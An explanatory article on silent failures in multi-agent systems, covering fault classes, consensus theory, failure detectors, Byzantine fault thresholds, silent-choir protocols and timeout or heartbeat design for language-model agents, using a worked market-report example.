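# Silent failure of one agent in a system of many interacting AI agents

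## What it means for an agent to fail silently

An agent is a program that works on a task independently and exchanges messages with other agents. The agent is a process on a networked machine in older work on distributed computing, a robot in swarm robotics, and a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a database in most recent work on AI. A multi-agent system is a group of agents working on one job. A failure in such a system is silent when the agents that depend on the failed one receive no signal that it has failed.

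Kuz and Heiser (2020) point out in *Fault Tolerance*, a set of university lecture notes, that failure on a single machine is almost always total, since the application goes down when the operating system crashes. In a distributed system, one part can fail while the rest keeps running, which engineers call partial failure. The surviving agents then have to work out what happened from the messages they receive, and sometimes from the absence of messages they expected.

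### Three arrangements and a missing price section

How much the other agents depend on a failed one varies with how the system is arranged. In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one hands over. For example, a planner writes instructions, a worker carries them out, and a verifier checks the result. In a second common design, a coordinator hands out subtasks and combines the results, and the workers need not talk to each other. In a third, peers share the work and decide together without a leader. According to Kuz and Heiser, doing without a coordinator removes a single point of failure but makes decisions more complicated.

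Suppose a coordinator and four workers are writing a market report on electric bicycles. At 9:00 the coordinator assigns demand to worker A, competing manufacturers to B, prices to C and regulation to D. Only C has access to the price data. The coordinator expects each section within twenty minutes, and by 9:20 A, B and D have delivered theirs. At 9:30 C still has sent nothing since the assignments went out.

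If the same four workers formed a chain and passed one draft along, C's silence would leave D with nothing to work on, and D might not know that anything was due. If the workers were peers instead, A, B and D would each have to decide what C's silence meant, and they might disagree.

### What the coordinator sees

Engineers usually classify faults by how the faulty component behaves, whatever the cause, because other components have to cope with that behavior. In a crash fault, the agent stops permanently. In an omission fault, it keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. In a timing fault, it replies outside the agreed interval. A Byzantine fault allows any behavior, including sending conflicting messages to different agents. Fail-stop is the convenient case, in which the agent halts and the others can reliably detect that it has. The examples below apply each of these to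 worker C.

| Fault | What has happened to C | What the coordinator sees at 9:30 | What it sees later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | C's process died at 9:04 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Omission, sending | C finished at 9:15, but its reply never got out | Nothing | Perhaps an answer, if it asks again |
| Omission, receiving | The assignment never reached C, which sits idle | Nothing | Perhaps an answer, if it asks again |
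| Lateness | C is waiting for a slow database | Nothing | A complete and correct section at 9:50 |
| Byzantine | Anything; for example, C has told B that the prices are done | Nothing, or a price table that may be wrong | Anything |
| Fail-stop | C halted at 9:04 | A reliable sign that C has halted | Whatever work C had saved |

At 9:30, the crash, both omissions and the lateness look the same, and a Byzantine worker can imitate any of them. Kuz and Heiser make the same point about ordinary remote requests, where a client that has received no answer cannot tell whether the server crashed, the reply was lost or the request never arrived.

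The ambiguity also arises with language models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When Messages Go Wrong* by disturbing the lower layers of the network in 3,600 runs and recording what the receiving agent observed. A timeout could come from packet loss, variable delay, a temporary split in the network or a reset connection, among other things. One cause could also produce several symptoms. A fixed delay showed up as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%.

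The classes are nested. A crash is an omission that never ends, and Byzantine behavior includes everything else in the table, so a system that can handle Byzantine faults can handle all the others. This requires more redundancy. According to Kuz and Heiser, a group of identical workers can survive k faults with k + 1 members if the faults are fail-stop, but needs 2k + 1 if they are arbitrary, because the correct answers must form a majority. The coordinator would need three copies of C to guard against one bad price table, but only two to guard against one fail-stop fault.

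The requirement rises again if the members have to agree among themselves and no outsider counts the votes. The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes this problem using an army whose generals include traitors. The paper shows that with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so it takes four members to cope with one traitor. A member can act like a traitor without malice. A worker with corrupted memory may send different price tables to two other workers, and so may a language model that answers the same question twice.

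*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists three requirements for a fail-stop processor. It must halt before a wrong result becomes visible to the other processors, they must be able to detect that it has halted, and part of its storage must survive the failure and stay readable. If C in the example were fail-stop, the coordinator could trust whatever C sent before 9:04, would not have to guess whether C had halted, and could give C's saved work to another agent.

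Real processors have none of these properties, as Schneider concedes, and most are not even good approximations. To withstand a single failure, Schneider's approximation runs the program on two processors, keeps its storage on three, and orders a halt when the two copies of the program differ in what they try to write. No finite amount of hardware can fully provide these properties, since enough simultaneous failures can disable the error detection itself. A worker that sends "I cannot finish" before it stops tries to do something similar with far fewer resources, but this depends on the worker noticing the problem and still being able to send.

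### Two meanings of "silent failure"

The failures described so far have mostly been non-responses, where an expected message does not arrive. Suppose instead that C replies at 9:18 with a neatly formatted table in which half the prices are a year old. The message has the expected form and raises no error, and the coordinator pastes it into the report. This is undetected wrong output. Kuz and Heiser would classify it as a response failure, separate from crashes and omissions, but recent writing on language-model agents uses "silent failure" for both non-response and undetected wrong output, and often means the latter.

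*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) limits silent failure to a reply from a tool that is well formed, carries the status code for success and contains a wrong number. It contrasts this with errors and timeouts, which are easy to see. In the opening scenario of *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one agent fails to pass critical context to another, no error or timeout follows, and the task completes with slightly worse output that the operator notices three cycles later. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classifies 75.17% of the failures across all its experiments as "silent semantic failures".

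*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers a wider range of failures. Wu ran a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and describes 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. In some, an expected action never happened. For example, a feature meant to write health scores into shared state never ran. In others, a model produced fluent but false text. In all of them, the error signal never reached a human in usable form, and the silence lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Because Wu selected the incidents for being silent, they can't be used to estimate how common silence is, but they show that both kinds occur in one running system.

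Some cases are borderline between missing output and wrong output. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 300 recorded runs in which an agent had a relevant result available, but the agents ignored it, left it out of the discussion or did not share it with those who needed it. When a worker sends a message without the one figure that mattered, the receiver is in the same position as with undetected wrong output.

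The distinction matters because the two kinds call for different checks. A clock and a list of expected sections are enough to notice that C's section is missing, but noticing that its prices are old requires looking at the prices. Zhou and colleagues count a failure as silent when the work continues past the fault without immediate rejection or termination and the task later fails. This definition covers both missing and incomplete messages. Among failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those caused by partial content were silent, compared with 2.3% of those caused by lost requests and none of those caused by lost handoffs of finished evidence. I would not conclude from this that missing messages are rarely silent in general.

 

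The workflows ran in a fixed order, so a missing message tended to hold up a step that needed it. In a looser system, where nobody is due to hear from C at a particular time, the same loss could easily go unnoticed.

### Safety, liveness and time

Two terms from the theory of concurrent programs help describe what each kind of failure puts at risk. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties that a correct program must have into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. (This "safety" is narrower than the one in "AI safety".) For the market report, a safety property might be that no price appears in it unless someone looked it up, and a liveness property might be that the report eventually gets finished.

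A coordinator that waits forever for C preserves safety but loses liveness. One that makes up plausible prices at 9:30 finishes the report but violates safety. It could also publish the report with a visible gap where the prices should be. That satisfies both properties if an incomplete report counts as finished, which whoever commissioned the report has to decide in advance. Non-response therefore threatens liveness first and can then threaten safety through the way other agents respond, while undetected wrong output threatens safety directly.

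Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999), stresses that a liveness property does not predict when the good thing will happen. Whether the coordinator can set a deadline depends on what it knows about timing. A synchronous system has firm upper limits on how long a message takes and how long an agent needs to respond. If a message takes at most 5 seconds and a section at most 20 minutes, C's answer must arrive within 20 minutes and 10 seconds of the request, and silence after that proves that something has broken. If the network never loses messages, the fault must lie with C.

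An asynchronous system has no such limits. (The term does not refer to whether the coordinator does other work while it waits.) A worker that delivers at 9:50 has committed no fault, because it had no limit to exceed. The coordinator cannot tell a slow worker from a dead one by the length of the silence alone. Partially synchronous systems fall between the two, with limits that exist but are unknown, or that hold only eventually.

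Gärtner prefers to design for the asynchronous case because a method that works there works everywhere, while a method for synchronous systems may fail if a single timing assumption is wrong. Language-model agents seem closer to the asynchronous case. The time C needs depends on how busy the model's provider is and how many tool calls the task requires. The coordinator usually knows neither, so its choice of twenty minutes is a guess.

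### What can silence a language-model agent

At least six ordinary events could explain the missing price section:

- The provider that serves C's model returns an error, and C's program stops or keeps retrying without telling anyone.
- C hits a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may make in a given period. If all five agents share an account, the others may have used up the allowance. C is late, and may recover by itself.
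- C's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, fills up with price tables. The next request fails, or the surrounding software drops older text, possibly including the instruction to report back.
- A tool call never ends. The database query hangs, or C repeats the same search over and over. From the host machine C looks busy.
- The network or the messaging software loses a message. C may have done everything right and have no reason to send its section again.
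- An operator stops C on purpose, perhaps to save money or because it was misbehaving.

In most of these cases, someone or something already has the missing information. The provider issued an error code, the host can detect whether the process is running, and the operator knows about the stop. Wu notes that failures of the services that run the models are easy to notice because they show up in availability and response times. The failure becomes silent when nothing passes the signal on to the agents waiting for the work.

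An error can also lead an agent to produce plausible output instead of going silent. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved an error page from a failed web request where a model expected news. The model wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to the company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". If the same thing had happened to worker C, the coordinator would have received a plausible but unfounded price section on time.

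## What silence can and cannot tell the other agents

In an asynchronous system, agents waiting for a worker cannot tell whether it is slow or dead. Suppose C is slow and will deliver its section at 10:00. Until then, the coordinator receives nothing from C, just as it would if C had died at 9:04.

A coordinator with sole authority can set a deadline and accept that it will sometimes abandon a working agent. Peers that must reach a common decision have a harder problem, because they may draw different conclusions from the same silence. Suppose A, B and C have no coordinator and must decide together whether to publish the report today (1) or hold it (0). Each starts with a preference. Every working agent must eventually decide, no two may decide differently, and the decision must match at least one agent's initial preference. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. A version of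 it arises in a database spread over several machines, which must either all record a transaction or all discard it.

### Why one possible crash rules out guaranteed agreement

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one agent may crash without notice. In such a protocol, an agent's next action depends only on its starting value and the messages it has received, not on a clock or a random choice.

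Most of the assumptions make the problem easier. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, no agent sends false messages, and only one agent has to reach a decision eventually. But delays can be any length, and the agents have no synchronized clocks and cannot detect when another agent has stopped working.

The proof sorts the states of the whole system by what can still happen. A state consists of every agent's memory plus all the messages in transit. Call it open if the agents could still end up with either 0 or 1, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and settled if only one outcome remains possible. (The paper's terms are "bivalent" and "univalent".)

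At least one starting state must be open. If the initial preferences of A, B and C always settled the outcome, then in the sequence of starting states 000, 001, 011 and 111, the first would have to lead to 0 and the last to 1, so the outcome would flip between two neighbors. Suppose it flips between 001 and 011, which differ only in B's preference. If B crashes before it sends anything, A and C receive the same messages in both cases. Because the protocol has to cope with one crash, A and C must still reach a decision, and it must be the same from both states. One of the two states can therefore lead to a different outcome from the one its preferences were supposed to settle, so that state is open.

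The system can also stay open. Fischer and colleagues show that from any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after a few other steps, without settling the outcome. If delivering a particular message to some agent B always settled the outcome, there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering that message settles on 0 in one and on 1 in the other.

Suppose B has a message waiting, and the outcome must be 0 if B receives it now but 1 if one particular other step happens first. If that step is A's or C's, it doesn't affect B's, so both orders lead to the same state. That state would have to lead to both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so the other step must also be B's. Now suppose B goes quiet before taking either step. A and C have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But B may only be slow, in which case it can still take either step after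 they decide, and one of the two would require an outcome that contradicts their decision.

Fischer and colleagues use this result to construct a run that never ends. The agents take turns, and each turn ends with one agent receiving its oldest waiting message. The order of delivery keeps the outcome open. Every message arrives and no agent crashes. The agents fail to decide only because their protocol has to allow for a possible crash.

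The endless run occurs only if the network delivers messages in an unhelpful order every time, and Fischer and colleagues stress that practical solutions remain possible under more realistic timing assumptions or weaker requirements. For example, some protocols have agents flip coins and reach a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty. The result also depends on the possibility that an agent dies partway through. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of the agents are alive at the start and none dies along the way, even though the agents don't know in advance which are dead.

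### Failure detectors that are allowed to be wrong

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg keep the asynchronous model but give each agent a failure detector, which maintains a list of the agents it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, may change, and may differ between agents.

Chandra and Toueg describe failure detectors by what they achieve, without specifying how they work. Completeness concerns missed crashes, and accuracy concerns false suspicions.

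| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Eventually, every working agent permanently suspects every crashed agent |
| Weak completeness | Eventually, for every crashed agent, some working agent permanently suspects it |
| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects an agent before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is some working agent that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong accuracy | After some point, no working agent suspects another working agent |
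| Eventual weak accuracy | After some point, there is some working agent that no working agent suspects |

It is easy to make a failure detector complete or accurate if it doesn't have to be both. Marking every agent as suspect all the time makes it perfectly complete, and never marking any agent as suspect makes it perfectly accurate.

The gap between weak and strong completeness matters little, because agents can close it by sharing their suspicions. Each agent regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others. When an agent receives B's list, it adds B's suspects to its own list and removes B, since the message shows that B is running. If only one agent has noticed C's crash, the others soon suspect C too. If C is alive after all, the others remove it from their lists when they receive its next message.

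An *eventually strong* detector combines strong completeness with eventual weak accuracy. It may wrongly suspect every working agent at some point, and it may suspect all but one of them forever. Chandra and Toueg prove that such a detector is still enough for consensus, as long as a majority of the agents keep working.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because no algorithm can build such a detector in a fully asynchronous system. In practice, engineers approximate one with heartbeats and timeouts, lengthening the timeout after each false suspicion. A real system also needs the detector to behave well only long enough for the agents to finish, not forever.

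### Agreement with a rotating coordinator

In Chandra and Toueg's algorithm, the agents take turns as coordinator in an order fixed beforehand. Each agent keeps a current estimate of the decision, together with the number of the round in which it last adopted that estimate, which is 0 at the start. Every round has four steps:

1. Every agent sends its estimate and round number to the current coordinator.
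2. The coordinator waits for estimates from a majority, picks one with the highest round number and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each agent waits until the proposal arrives or its detector suspects the coordinator. If the proposal arrives first, the agent adopts it, marks it with the current round number and replies yes. Otherwise it replies no. Either way it moves on.
4. The coordinator waits for replies from a majority. If they are all yes, it broadcasts the decision, which every agent relays before acting on it. If not, the next agent in line tries again.

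Suppose A's estimate is "publish", while B's and C's are "hold". A coordinates round 1. It collects its own estimate and B's, both marked 0, and proposes "publish". B adopts the proposal, marks it 1 and replies yes. With A's own yes, that makes two out of three. A then crashes before announcing anything. C suspects that A has crashed, replies no and keeps "hold" as its estimate.

In round 2, B is coordinator and needs two estimates. It has "publish", marked 1, from itself and "hold", marked 0, from C. It must take the one with the higher mark, so it proposes to publish, and C agrees. If A had announced its decision to anyone before it crashed, the others would still have reached the same decision.

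The detector matters only in step 3, which is the only step where an agent waits for a message from a specific other agent, according to Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* (2026). Elsewhere, the coordinator waits for any majority, which will always respond eventually. In step 3, completeness ensures that no agent waits forever for a dead coordinator. Eventual weak accuracy ensures that the coordinator's role eventually reaches an agent that nobody suspects, and the round then succeeds.

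The "no" in step 3 goes to a coordinator that the sender believes is dead. The Harvard notes call these replies critical. If the suspicion is false, the coordinator is alive and waiting for a majority of replies, and it could get stuck without the refusals. An agent that gives up on a teammate therefore has a reason to tell that teammate.

Chandra and Toueg show that even if the failure detector misbehaves all the time, agents running their algorithm never reach conflicting decisions (safety), though they may never decide at all (a loss of liveness). A team that treats every timeout as proof of death and acts on it lacks this protection against conflicting decisions.

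### Why crashes take 2f + 1 agents and lies take 3f + 1

Let *n* be the number of agents and *f* the largest number that may fail. An agent that waits to hear from more than *n* − *f* agents, itself included, may wait forever, because the other *f* may have failed. Suppose that one group of *n* − *f* agents supports one decision and another group of that size supports a later one. For the later group to take account of the earlier decision, the two groups must share an agent. Together they have 2(*n* − *f*) places to fill with only *n* agents, so they share at least *n* − 2*f* agents, which is at least one when *n* is 2*f* + 1 or more.

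For *f* = 1, three agents are enough. Each decision needs two of them, and any two pairs chosen from three agents share a member. In the example above, the shared member was B, which carried A's proposal into round 2.

Chandra and Toueg use a partition argument to show that two agents cannot guarantee agreement if either may die and their failure detector is only eventually accurate. Suppose A and B could guarantee it. If B is dead from the start and A prefers 0, A must eventually decide 0 alone. If A is dead from the start and B prefers 1, B must eventually decide 1 alone. Now suppose both are alive, but the network delays all messages between them until both have decided. Each suspects the other until then, which is possible because an eventually accurate detector can be wrong for any finite length of time. A cannot distinguish this from B's death, so it decides 0, and B decides 1 for the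 same reason. The general proof replaces A and B with two halves of a larger group.

The majority is needed because any working agent might be falsely suspected. If there is at least one working agent that nobody ever suspects, another algorithm by Chandra and Toueg works as long as one agent survives, so *f* + 1 agents are enough to tolerate *f* crashes. This matches the earlier figure of *k* + 1 workers for fail-stop faults, where the others could reliably detect a halt.

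Byzantine faults need a larger overlap because a shared member might be faulty. With three agents and *f* = 1, a faulty C can send A a vote to publish and B a vote to hold. A and B each count two votes out of three and reach different decisions. Any two deciding groups must therefore share at least *f* + 1 members, so that at least one shared member is not faulty. The minimum overlap is *n* − 2*f*, and requiring *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1 gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With four agents, each decision needs three votes, so any two groups of three share at least two members, at most one of which is faulty.

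That argument assumes an asynchronous network. Known time limits do not lower the threshold by themselves, because an agent may still be unable to tell which of the others is lying. Suppose a coordinator sends an order to A and B, which then compare what they received. A receives "publish", but B reports receiving "hold". Either B is lying or the coordinator sent them different orders, and A cannot tell which. A must obey the coordinator if it is honest, so A has to publish in both cases. By the same reasoning, B must obey the order it received. When the coordinator is the liar, A therefore publishes and B holds.

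Adding a third worker solves this. Each worker tells the other two which order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If the coordinator is honest and one worker lies, the two honest workers each have at least two copies of the true order. If the coordinator lies, all three workers are honest, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same majority. The impossibility also holds for larger *f*, because 3*f* agents can be treated as three groups of *f*.

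When message delays have a limit, fewer than 3*f* + 1 agents can be enough if messages are digitally signed. If the coordinator signs its orders, B cannot forge one, and two conflicting signed orders show that the coordinator is faulty. Signatures do not lower the threshold when delays have no limit, because a faulty agent can sign two contradictory votes and network delays can stop the other agents from comparing them before they decide.

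### Silence as a message

When delays have a known limit, silence can carry information. Lamport's *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1984) assumes that a message arrives within a fixed time δ of the event that triggers it, and that the clocks of any two working agents differ by at most ε. Suppose C is to send a warning at 9:20 if something is wrong with the prices, and otherwise to send nothing. If δ is 5 seconds and ε is 1 second, then once the coordinator's own clock reads 9:20:06, it can treat the absence of a warning as a message, which Lamport calls a null message. He points out that agents with nanosecond clocks could exchange a billion messages a second this way, almost all of them null and so requiring no transmission.

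However, a halted agent can send only null messages, so, as Lamport notes, a null message can mean "I have failed". For the coordinator, silence at 9:20:06 means either that the prices are fine or that something has failed.

In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) worked out when this ambiguity disappears. They assume that the protocol is deterministic and runs in rounds on a shared clock, every message arrives by the end of its round, agents fail only by crashing, and at most *f* agents crash. An agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every possible run that would look the same to that agent.

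Under these assumptions, if an agent would have spoken had a fact been false, its silence shows only that the fact is true or the agent has crashed. Among *f* + 1 such agents, at least one is working, so silence from all of them shows that the fact is true. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir.

Their Silent Choir Theorem shows that something like this is unavoidable. Suppose agent *j* starts with a private value of 0 or 1, and agent *i* comes to know at time *m* that the value is 1, although no chain of messages leads from *j* to *i*. Then *m* is greater than 0, and more than *f* agents either crash in that run or had been reached by a chain of messages from *j* by time *m* − 1, counting *j* itself as reached. If there were *f* or fewer such agents, they could all have crashed without passing anything on, so the value could have been 0 and *i* would have received exactly the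 same messages.

Suppose at most one agent can crash (*f* = 1), and A needs to know whether C has finished checking the prices. If only C would raise the alarm, A learns very little from silence, because C may have crashed before finishing the check. D therefore acts as a witness. In round 1, C sends D a message if the check is finished. In round 2, C warns A if the check is unfinished, and D warns A if it received nothing from C. If A hears from neither, it can rely on the prices, because at least one of C and D is working and would have warned A if the check were unfinished.

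With only one recipient this saves no messages, since C could have sent its confirmation straight to A. It saves messages when many agents need to know. Goren and Moses apply the idea to the database problem, in which agents may commit a transaction only if every one of them voted for it. With five agents and *f* = 1, their STEALTH protocol takes five messages when all goes well. Four agents send their yes votes to the fifth, which then tells one of them that it has received all the votes. The fifth agent and the one it tells form the choir. If no error message arrives in the next round, everyone commits. If a vote had been missing, both choir members would have sent everyone an error message, and a single crash could not have silenced both. A protocol that does not use silence needs at least eight messages.

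Having enough informed agents is necessary but does not guarantee that the silence will inform the recipient. In *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) call the theorem's condition "far from being sufficient" and give an exact one for runs in which nothing goes wrong. Even if the silences of any *f* agents mean nothing, there must still be a path from the source to the recipient made up of real messages and other agents' silences.

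In one example with *f* = 2, a source reports a value of 1 to two intermediaries with real messages and to a third by silence, and all three then stay silent towards the recipient. Whichever two agents crash, at least one path would still have carried a warning. Real messages to the recipient take a lot of resources in this network, so the scheme uses only 2 units when nothing goes wrong, compared with 1,001 for a simple chain of messages. If something goes wrong, it can use up to 3,003.

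### "No objection means approval"

Many teams let an agent circulate a plan, set a deadline and go ahead if nobody objects. Suppose the coordinator of the market report announces at 9:40 that it will publish at 9:50 unless it hears otherwise, and nobody replies. If at most one of its four workers can crash, at least three had no objection. That may be enough if the coordinator needs broad support, but it would not hear about a problem that only the crashed worker knew of.

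The rule therefore depends on who could have objected to what. Only C has access to the price data, so C's silence about the prices shows little. If D had also checked the prices and would have objected to any error, the silence of both would be reliable for *f* = 1. Asking A and B as well adds nothing if neither can see the data.

D also stays silent if the 9:40 announcement never reached it, regardless of how it would judge the prices. The results on silent choirs assume a network that loses no messages. In STEALTH, a choir member also raises the alarm when an expected message fails to arrive, but this works only if members have a schedule of when messages are due. A language-model worker that runs only when called cannot detect a missing call, so the software around the model would have to keep the schedule and raise the alarm.

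The number *f* also has to be realistic. Two reviewers protect against one crash only if a single cause is unlikely to stop both. If they share a provider account, one rate limit could silence them together. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (Goren and Moses, 2019) notes that the same reasoning extends to related failures if the designer picks a group whose members never all fail together. For language-model agents, that might mean putting reviewers on different providers and accounts.

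Some decisions avoid the problem because a failure is enough reason to choose the default. In the database problem, agents may abandon a transaction if any agent votes no or fails, so they don't need to know which of the two a silence means. For the market report, the equivalent rule would be to publish only after every worker has explicitly approved. This is safe, but one crashed worker can delay the report indefinitely.

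### What changes when agents may be Byzantine

A silent choir still works when agents may behave arbitrarily, because any *f* + 1 agents include at least one that follows the protocol. But in the earlier example, if the witness D stays silent because C confirmed the check, and C was lying, then D's silence shows only that C made the claim. D would have to check the prices itself to vouch for them.

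Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) point out that Byzantine agents also make the messages that do arrive unreliable. When agents can only crash, one alarm proves that something is wrong. A Byzantine agent can raise an alarm without having observed anything, so if up to *f* agents may be Byzantine, alarms from *f* + 1 different agents are needed to be sure that at least one came from a correct agent. Fruzsa and colleagues also cite their earlier proof that an agent in an asynchronous Byzantine system can never know that it is working correctly, because its memory may be corrupted. The other agents can therefore put only limited trust in a worker's report that it is fine.

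Goren and Moses (2019) apply "no objection means approval" to this setting. Agents that favor a proposal stay silent for one round, and the rest send an objection to everyone. An agent that receives no objections knows that every honest agent was in favor, so it approves the proposal and stops. It learns nothing about what the faulty agents wanted. When every agent is in favor and none is faulty, the decision takes one round and no messages.

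Objections are harder to handle. The smallest group that can tolerate one Byzantine member (*f* = 1) has four agents. In that group, an agent that receives one objection still approves, because the objection may come from the faulty agent. An agent that receives two objections enters a conventional consensus protocol in favor of approval, because the faulty agent may have objected to only some members, so another agent may have counted one objection and already approved. An agent that receives three or more enters the protocol with its original preference.

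A lone honest objector therefore loses. This is acceptable for consensus as Goren and Moses define it, because an outcome is required only when all honest agents start with the same preference. But if C were the only worker to notice that the prices in the market report were out of date, the report would be published with the wrong prices. Letting any single objection stop publication would prevent this, but a faulty worker could then block every report. Having agents send evidence with their objections avoids this tradeoff. If C attaches the current price list, the coordinator can check the complaint directly instead of counting votes.

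## Detecting a silent agent with timeouts, heartbeats and probes

Implementations of Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors infer a failure from how long an expected message has been missing. They differ in which message they expect and which part of the system waits for it.

### Fixed timeouts

The simplest detector is a timer on the agent's answer, such as the twenty minutes the coordinator allows worker C. If C crashed at 9:04, the coordinator notices sixteen minutes later, when the timer runs out at 9:20. It will also suspect C at 9:20 if C is only slow. A shorter timer would reveal the crash sooner but cause more false suspicions.

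One timeout rarely suits every operation. *T1* (2026) describes a system for training language-model agents in which a training step takes about an hour. In its typical failure, one unresponsive process held up all the others at a synchronization point, and the job eventually failed with an error message that named the synchronization point instead of the process. The designers gave every control operation a deadline but set none for bulk data transfers, which can legitimately take minutes. They also gave each process 600 seconds to start, because the first step is always slow. After that, the system checks every 30 seconds and allows 120 seconds for a response.

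### How likely is it that worker C has crashed?

Bayes' rule shows how much a given silence should worry the coordinator. Let *q* be the probability that C crashes before it answers, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of working agents that still haven't answered after *t* minutes. A crashed agent never answers, so

P(crashed | silent at *t*) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) *S*(*t*)).

Suppose that 2% of workers crash and the others take five minutes on average to answer. Out of 1,000 assignments, 20 end in a crash. If answer times follow an exponential distribution, where a worker is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has been working, about 18 of the other 980 are still in progress after twenty minutes. The coordinator then has 38 silent workers, 20 of which have crashed, so the probability that a silent worker has crashed is 0.53.

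The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. The right-hand column below uses a heavy-tailed distribution, *S*(*t*) = (1 + *t*/5)^−2, with the same five-minute average, but a few workers take far longer.

| Minutes of silence | Probability of a crash, exponential | Probability of a crash, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The coordinator would have to wait about 95 minutes in the heavy-tailed case to be as sure of a crash as it is after 30 minutes in the exponential case. A live worker that has been silent for 30 minutes needs, on average, another 5 minutes in the exponential case and another 35 minutes in the heavy-tailed case.

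The result also depends on the assumed crash rate. If only 0.2% of workers crash, the exponential figure at 30 minutes falls from 0.89 to 0.45. In practice, *q* should also include workers whose answers got lost, since they stay silent too. How sure the coordinator needs to be depends on how much harm acting on a false suspicion would do, which the formula leaves out.

### Why language-model agents are hard to time

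The heavy-tailed column appears more realistic for language-model agents. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten applications and found that runs were long and heavy-tailed. In half of the applications, most of the time went to components other than the language model, such as searches and databases, so even a precise estimate of the model's speed would not have predicted the total run time.

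Changing the model can also make an old timeout useless. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), tasks took 5.8 minutes on average with one model and 10.8 with another. Response times for a single tool, the command line, varied by three orders of magnitude.

Timing each tool call separately has the same problem. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 70% of the tool calls made by Claude coding agents finished in under a second. Only 4.9% took longer than a minute, but those accounted for 92% of the total tool time. If a coordinator treats every call over a minute as a hang, a worker that makes twenty calls has a 63% chance of being wrongly suspected at least once, assuming slow calls are legitimate and occur independently.

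Slow tools are not necessarily unreliable. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), calls that hand work to another agent can take up most of the time, while shell commands, file edits and file reads more often lead to errors and retries. A coordinator could therefore do better by recording response times separately for each kind of work, if it has handled enough of each.

### Heartbeats

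With heartbeats, the coordinator doesn't have to guess how long the work will take. C's program sends a short message at regular intervals, and the coordinator restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer runs out, the coordinator suspects that C has failed.

The timeout has to exceed the heartbeat interval by enough to allow for lost or late messages. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI agents, proposes 2.5 intervals, which tolerates one lost heartbeat plus some variation in delay. If C sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and crashes at 9:04, the coordinator suspects it within about 25 seconds, even though the price section isn't due until 9:20. Similarly, in *HearthNet* (2026), a system of language-model agents that run a smart home, the root agent marks a manager agent as unresponsive after two missed intervals, with a default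 of 60 seconds.

*The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes a long-distance test that shows why a small allowance for lost heartbeats may not be enough. A computer in Switzerland sent heartbeats to one in Japan about ten times a second for a week. Neither machine failed, and only 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats went missing. But the losses came in 814 bursts, the longest lasting about two minutes. A detector that tolerated only one lost heartbeat would have repeatedly suspected a healthy machine. The 25-second rule would also fail during a two-minute outage.

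### Suspicion as a number

Hayashibara and colleagues proposed that a detector should output a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. Let *t* be the time since the last heartbeat, and let *P*later(*t*) be the probability that a working sender leaves a gap longer than *t* between two heartbeats. The level of suspicion is

φ = −log10 *P*later(*t*).

The detector stores the arrival times of recent heartbeats (1,000 in most of the tests) and calculates the mean and variance of the gaps between them. It assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and calculates the probability of a gap at least as long as the current one.

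Suppose C's heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Then φ reaches 1 after 12.6 seconds of silence, 2 after 14.7 and 3 after 16.2. If the network becomes less regular and the standard deviation rises to 5 seconds, φ takes about 25 seconds to reach 3. The timeout adjusts without the coordinator having to change its threshold.

A φ of 2 means that a working sender would leave a gap this long only 1% of the time, not that C is 99% likely to be dead. In the earlier example, *S*(*t*) serves as *P*later(*t*), so 30 minutes of silence give a φ of 2.6 in the exponential case and 1.7 in the heavy-tailed case. The coordinator still needs *q* to turn these values into the probabilities that C is dead, 0.89 and 0.50.

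When suspicion is expressed as a number, the coordinator can respond in stages. In an example by Hayashibara and colleagues, a coordinator stops sending new jobs to a worker at a low threshold, reassigns its unfinished jobs at a moderate one, and removes it from the team at a high one.

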